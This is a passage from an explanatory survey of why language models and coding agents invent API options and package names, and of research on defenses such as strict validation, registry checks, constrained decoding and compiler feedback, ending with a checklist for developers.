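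Outside experiments, agents seem to rarely consult API documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) analyzed 557 real coding sessions, in which agents read or wrote documentation 3,033 times. About 40 of these interactions (1.3%) involved an API reference, while 60.5% involved instruction files for agents or the agents' own working notes. The agents may have read a library's source code instead, which could serve the same purpose.

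Agents consulted documentation on their own initiative in 70.2% of cases and in response to errors in only 7.5%. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent has no reason to look up a name unless it is uncertain about it. The scheduling tool avoids this problem by instructing the agent to confirm every name.

Documentation can also be accurate and readable but lack the detail an agent needs. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) compared its own method of describing code with OpenWiki, a tool from LangChain that writes documentation for coding agents. On one task, an agent with OpenWiki's pages did no better than one with no documentation. The pages explained each module's public interface clearly but left out internal details that the tests depended on. This result comes from a single task in a paper that promotes a competing method, so it doesn't show that OpenWiki is generally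 unhelpful.

### Learning an API by trial

When an API has no documentation, an agent can try to learn what it does by calling it. Ashok, Thomason and May (2026), in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, tested how well models learn this way. They gave each model access to 741 small Python functions, all renamed `test_func` to hide what they did. For each function, the model saw two examples of inputs and outputs, could try any other inputs, and had to describe what the function did.

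Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2025, did best, but its descriptions were poor for more than 45% of the functions. Most models did about as well with only the two examples as they did when they could also call the function. Experimenting with the function helped the strongest models slightly.

More than 90% of the failures of the three best models came from faulty reasoning or too few experiments. The models often became confident in a theory early and stopped testing it. Misremembering earlier results caused only 0.7% of the failures.

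The test measures whether a model can work out how a function behaves, not whether it can recall or discover a name. An agent exploring a real API needs a valid name before it can make its first call. It could guess option names and watch for errors, but that would fail with software that silently ignores unknown options, because a wrong guess would produce no error.

Ashok and colleagues also showed that models can learn to explore better. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with feedback from a second copy that could see the correct description. The trained model ran more experiments before answering and performed as well as GPT-5-mini.

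## Trials of checking and restricting the output

Even with the right documentation in the prompt, a model can write a name that doesn't exist. Other software can check the output afterwards or block invalid names while the model writes. In one trial, blocking cut the rate of invented packages to zero. But checks raise false alarms, and a model blocked from writing an invalid name may write a real one that is wrong for the task.

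### Five checks on one line of code

JavaScript programs use the built-in function `fetch` to request data from a server. Suppose a programmer wants to give up if the server takes more than five seconds, and a model writes:

```
const response = await fetch(url, { timeout: 5000 });
```

Browsers follow the Fetch Standard, whose list of options does not include `timeout`. Axios, a popular library for the same purpose, does have a `timeout` option, so this may be a transplanted detail. With `fetch`, the programmer has to pass a signal that cancels the request:

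```
const response = await fetch(url, {
  signal: AbortSignal.timeout(5000)
});
```

The table shows what five kinds of check would make of the faulty line.

| Check | What it catches | Result for `timeout` |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Broken syntax | Passes |
| Existence in a registry or index | Invented packages and functions | Passes, because `fetch` exists |
| Schema or type check | Invented parameters, wrong types | TypeScript reports an unknown property |
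| Dry run | Errors that appear when the code runs | Passes, because browsers ignore unknown options |
| Test of behavior | Code that doesn't do what the programmer wanted | Fails if the test server is slow |

The early checks take little effort, so it makes sense to run them first, but later checks aren't always stricter. Here the type check finds a mistake that the later dry run misses. A plain JavaScript project has no type check, so only the behavior test would find the mistake. That test needs a server that takes more than five seconds to respond, because the faulty line and the correct one give the same result with a fast server.

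### Settings that reject unknown names

Many tools can reject unknown names, but not all of them do so by default.

Terraform's `validate` command rejects unknown arguments in resources. Terraform is less strict about variables, whose values users supply from outside the main files. If a user sets an undeclared variable, Terraform reports an error when the value comes from the command line, gives only a warning when it comes from a variables file, and does nothing when it comes from an environment variable.

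A Kubernetes server has three settings for unknown fields: `Ignore`, `Warn` and `Strict`. The default is `Warn`, under which the server drops the unknown field, accepts the rest of the manifest and returns a warning. The standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, asks for strict checking unless the user changes this, but other programs that contact the server may not. This command combines strict checking with a dry run:

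```
kubectl apply --dry-run=server --validate=strict -f app.yaml
```

JSON Schema, a common format for describing configuration files, allows unknown properties unless the schema forbids them:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "retries": { "type": "integer" }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Without the `additionalProperties` line, a file that sets `retrys` would pass validation. The line allows only properties listed in the same part of the schema, so it can wrongly reject valid properties when a schema combines several others. The `unevaluatedProperties` keyword, added in 2019, solves that problem.

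TypeScript, which adds type checks to JavaScript, reports `timeout` as an error when the options appear directly inside the call to `fetch`. It accepts the same mistake if the programmer first stores the options in a variable along with a valid one:

```
const options = { method: "GET", timeout: 5000 };
await fetch(url, options);
```

Writing `satisfies RequestInit` after the closing brace restores the error. Some build tools remove TypeScript's annotations without checking them, so a successful build doesn't show that the types are right. Running `tsc --noEmit` checks the types without generating any output files.

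### Detecting invented packages

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, combined a registry lookup with a second check for names that exist but look suspicious. Their program extracts package names from generated code and looks them up on PyPI. If a package exists, a classifier examines ten features, such as the wording of its name, the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. When either check flags a name, the model tries again, and after two failures a larger model takes over.

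The trial used Llama 3.1 8B and 300 requests, 105 of them designed to provoke inventions. The first attempt produced code with no flags for 62% of the requests, and the whole process raised this to 76%. The larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, fixed only 14 of the 85 cases it received. It comes from the same family and often invented the same names.

About half of the 179 flags were for names missing from PyPI, and 90 were for registered packages. Raj and Sahu describe the registered ones as low-quality lookalikes, but they did not inspect each one, and many of the flags were probably false alarms. The most common flagged name was `pil`, with 36 flags, but `import PIL` is the correct way to import Pillow, an image library. Another 18 flags were for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also the correct import names of well-known packages.

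`import tabula` correctly loads `tabula-py`, a library that extracts tables from PDF files, but `pip install tabula` installs a different package. The program extracts names from both import and install lines, and the paper doesn't count them separately, so it is uncertain how many of the 54 flags are real mistakes.

Fixing false alarms also accounts for most of the paper's headline improvement. The model used up its attempts on 79% of requests in the first version and 28.7% in the final version. The first version treated words such as `as` and `github` as package names, and it did not match `cv2` to `opencv-python`, the package that provides it. A simple rule using only the maintainers and the GitHub link performed as well as the classifier, although each test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names.

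Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, give each warning a probability so that a team can decide which warnings should block a change and which a person should review. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%. A registered package starts at 30% if it is less than 180 days old and lists no author. The researchers chose the 30% by judgment, and it is equivalent to having seen three bad packages in ten. If a reviewer finds that the next flagged package is legitimate, the figure falls to three in 11, or 27%.

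The researchers collected 1,734 programs from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 1,134 were for ordinary tasks from BigCodeBench, and none imported a nonexistent package once the researchers had allowed for import names such as `cv2`. Churilov's rates of 3.6% to 5.0% are much higher, probably because those prompts covered a wider range of packages and the count included installation commands. The other 600 programs answered requests that named obscure or invented libraries, and 244 of them contained an invented import. The registry check caught 215 of these and raised ten false alarms.

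Checking each package's age and author added ten more flags, all for `pyzenith` or `chartcraft`, two real packages that the prompts had asked for by name. All ten were counted as false alarms, which lowered precision (the share of flags that were correct) from 95.6% to 91.5%. Hillah and colleagues don't say either package is malicious, so the extra check has not yet caught a confirmed attack.

### Self-checks and retraining

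Another approach is to have the model review its own answer. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared self-review with retrieval from the package registry and with five ways of changing how the software picks tokens. The table shows the average share of recommended packages that did not exist, weighting the eight small models equally.

| Language | No defense | Self-review | Retrieval |
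|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 33.4% | 13.3% |

Retrieval made the JavaScript results worse for seven of the eight models. The study suggests that the npm index or the search settings may be the cause, which would fit the evidence that a bad search can give worse results than no search.

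Always taking the most probable token, the simplest change to token selection, did as well as self-review on average. The average rate across the four languages was 25.6%, compared with 29.7% without a defense. This method also kept the most useful recommendations.

Wrongly counting Python's standard-library modules as inventions raised the measured rate by up to 9.4 points and changed the ranking of the methods. In Python, self-review did slightly better than the most-probable-token method when these modules were excluded, but slightly worse when they were counted.

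When prompts told the models to use fabricated packages, retrieval or self-review gave the lowest rate of invented package names in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. Retrieval cut Gemma 4B's rate in Python from 77.2% to 11.4%. But even with the best defense, most names were often still invented. For Llama 8B in Ruby, self-review reduced the rate from 90.4% to 62.4%. Methods that only adjust token probabilities were unreliable here because they add no information about which packages exist.

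Retraining can make a model invent fewer package names. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two models that Spracklen and colleagues had retrained on examples without invented packages. The rate of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama 7B. But retraining also damaged the models' general ability. Scores on the HumanEval programming test fell from 72.6% to 45.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 18.3% to 4.3% for CodeLlama. Retraining also has to be repeated as package registries change.

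### Blocking invalid names during generation

PackMonitor leaves the model unchanged and uses constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would lead to an invalid name. It works as follows:

1. Before anyone uses the model, the software converts a list of 706,618 PyPI packages into a map of every valid sequence of characters.
2. While the model writes prose or ordinary code, the software follows the output but changes nothing.
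3. When the model writes `pip install` in a code block, the restriction begins.
4. At each step, the software sets the probability of a token to zero unless the name so far, plus that token, matches the start of a listed package.
5. The model can end the name only when it matches a listed package in full.

Suppose the list contained only `protobuf`, `proto-plus` and `requests`, and the model had written `pip install proto`. With made-up probabilities, the next step would look like this:

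| Next token | Original probability | Allowed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `col` | 50% | No | 0% |
| `buf` | 30% | Yes | 75% |
| `-plus` | 10% | Yes | 25% |
| End of name | 10% | No | 0% |

The two allowed tokens keep their ratio of three to one, and their probabilities now add up to 100%. Without the restriction, the model would most likely have gone on to write `protocol`.

In tests on five models from 2023 and 2024, 3.3% to 8.4% of recommended packages did not exist, and PackMonitor reduced this to zero. It delayed each response by an average of 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. Building the map takes about four seconds, but the software does this once and saves the result.

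The zero follows from the design, since the software allows only names on the list. The result doesn't show that the models recommended the right packages, and the restriction can steer a model to a wrong one. In the paper's example, to install Google's Protocol Buffers, a model starts writing the invented name `google-protobuf` instead of the correct name, `protobuf`. If it has already written `google-` when the software blocks the rest, it can't go back and has to finish with the name of some real package that begins with `google-`.

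The models' HumanEval scores did not change with PackMonitor, but HumanEval is a weak test here because its problems rarely call for installing anything. The trial also covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers. Programmers and coding agents often list packages in separate files, which PackMonitor doesn't yet handle.

### Private projects and web services

The same method can restrict function names if the software knows which ones are valid at that point in the program. Chen and colleagues, who had found high rates of invention in a Huawei project, built a tool that finds the valid names by analyzing the project's files. The tool gives the model a summary of the related files, then lets the model write only the names of methods that exist. It also checks whether the method takes any arguments, but not what those arguments are.

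On 109 examples from Huawei's internal projects, the share of calls with a hallucination fell from 85.45% to 25.45% for the company's PanguCoder-11B model. Giving the model similar code from the project, without restricting its output, reduced the share only to 60.90%. The tool added about 0.03 seconds per call.

Most of the gain seems to have come from the project summary. In tests on public Java projects with six other models, adding the restriction to the full summary lowered the hallucination rate by about 12 points. The restriction alone would not have fixed the earlier example, in which CodeLlama wrote `getReact` instead of `willReact`. After starting with `get`, the model would have had to finish with `getCurrentActivity`, a real but irrelevant method. With the summary in the prompt, CodeLlama gave `will` a probability of about 99%. Calls to valid but wrong methods probably also explain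 many of the remaining hallucinations, since the study counts misuse as hallucination.

Web services are harder to check with ordinary tools. A program calls one by sending a request whose address and data contain names that the service defines. TypeScript treats an address as text, so an invented one passes the type check. But many services publish a schema in a format called OpenAPI, which software can check requests against instead.

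*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) introduced WAPIIBench, a set of nearly 400 tasks for four real web APIs. The benchmark runs the generated code safely and compares the result with the expected one. No open-source model solved more than 40% of the tasks. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) tested retrieval and constrained decoding with OpenAPI specifications on 24 models and two datasets. It calls the trends consistent and a solid basis for using both methods in practice.

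### Compiler feedback before the program is finished

Constrained decoding requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over which token comes next, which companies rarely give to users of closed models. It also gives the model no explanation of why a token was ruled out. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, produces messages explaining errors in the code, but it normally needs a complete program.

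In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) run the Rust compiler while the model is still writing. Their software copies the unfinished program, closes any open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit anywhere, and compiles the copy. If the compiler finds an error that no later code could fix, the software stops the model and has it start again with the error message in the prompt.

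The researchers tested seven recent models on two tasks, translating C programs into Rust and writing small programs that use recently changed library functions. Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of the programs failed to compile. Feedback on finished programs reduced this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during writing reduced it to 13.1%. The table shows results for four of the models on the second task, which is closer to the problem of rare API details.

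| Model | Compile errors: no feedback | Compile errors: feedback after | Compile errors: feedback during and after | Tests passed: feedback after | Tests passed: feedback during and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 65.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90.0% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 48.3% | 41.7% |

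For the strongest models, ordinary feedback on finished programs accounted for most of the improvement. Early feedback helped GLM 5.2 much more, but the small Qwen model passed fewer tests with it. The researchers note that weaker models often wrote the same faulty opening again.

Early feedback is also less useful for invented names than for other errors. The software found half of all errors within three lines, compared with 89 lines when the compiler waited for the whole file. But Rust allows a program to use a function before defining it, so the software can't treat an unknown name as an error until it's clear that no definition will follow. Among the quarter of errors that took longest to detect, 90.5% involved unknown names, imports, methods or functions.

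### When the name is real

A program can pass every check of its names and still be wrong. With both kinds of feedback, all of Claude Opus 4.8's programs for the changed functions compiled, but 13.3% failed their tests. In the `fetch` example, `AbortSignal.timeout(5)` would pass TypeScript's checks because the function exists and accepts a number, but the number is in milliseconds, so almost every request would fail.

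An attacker who registers an invented package name defeats a registry lookup. PackMonitor would also accept the name once someone updated its package list. Keeping an old list would block the attacker's package, but it would also block every legitimate package added since. A company could instead give PackMonitor a list of packages that its own staff have approved.

Checks of age, author and GitHub links are meant to catch such packages, but an attacker can fill in an author, add a link and wait for the package to age. Raj and Sahu acknowledge this weakness and did not test their detector against packages disguised this way.

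### A routine for an unfamiliar option

A developer who gets an unfamiliar option from a model can check it in a few steps:

1. **Look up the exact name in the reference for the installed version.** If the option isn't there, paste the relevant entry into the prompt and ask again, which helped models on CloudAPIBench when the entry was for the right function.
2. **Take the installation command from the project's own documentation.** A registry lookup would accept both `tabula` and `tabula-py`.
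3. **Turn on strict validation, then add an option that is obviously false.** If the tool accepts it, a clean run says nothing about the real option. Linux ignored invented password settings, and browsers ignore `timeout`.
4. **Create the situation that the option is for.** To test a time limit, use a slow server. To test a read-only setting, try to write something. Failed tests led the SWI-Prolog user to the false `access(readonly)` option.
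5. **If one name turns out to be invented, check the others in the same file.** In GPT-4o's Terraform files, errors tended to cluster.
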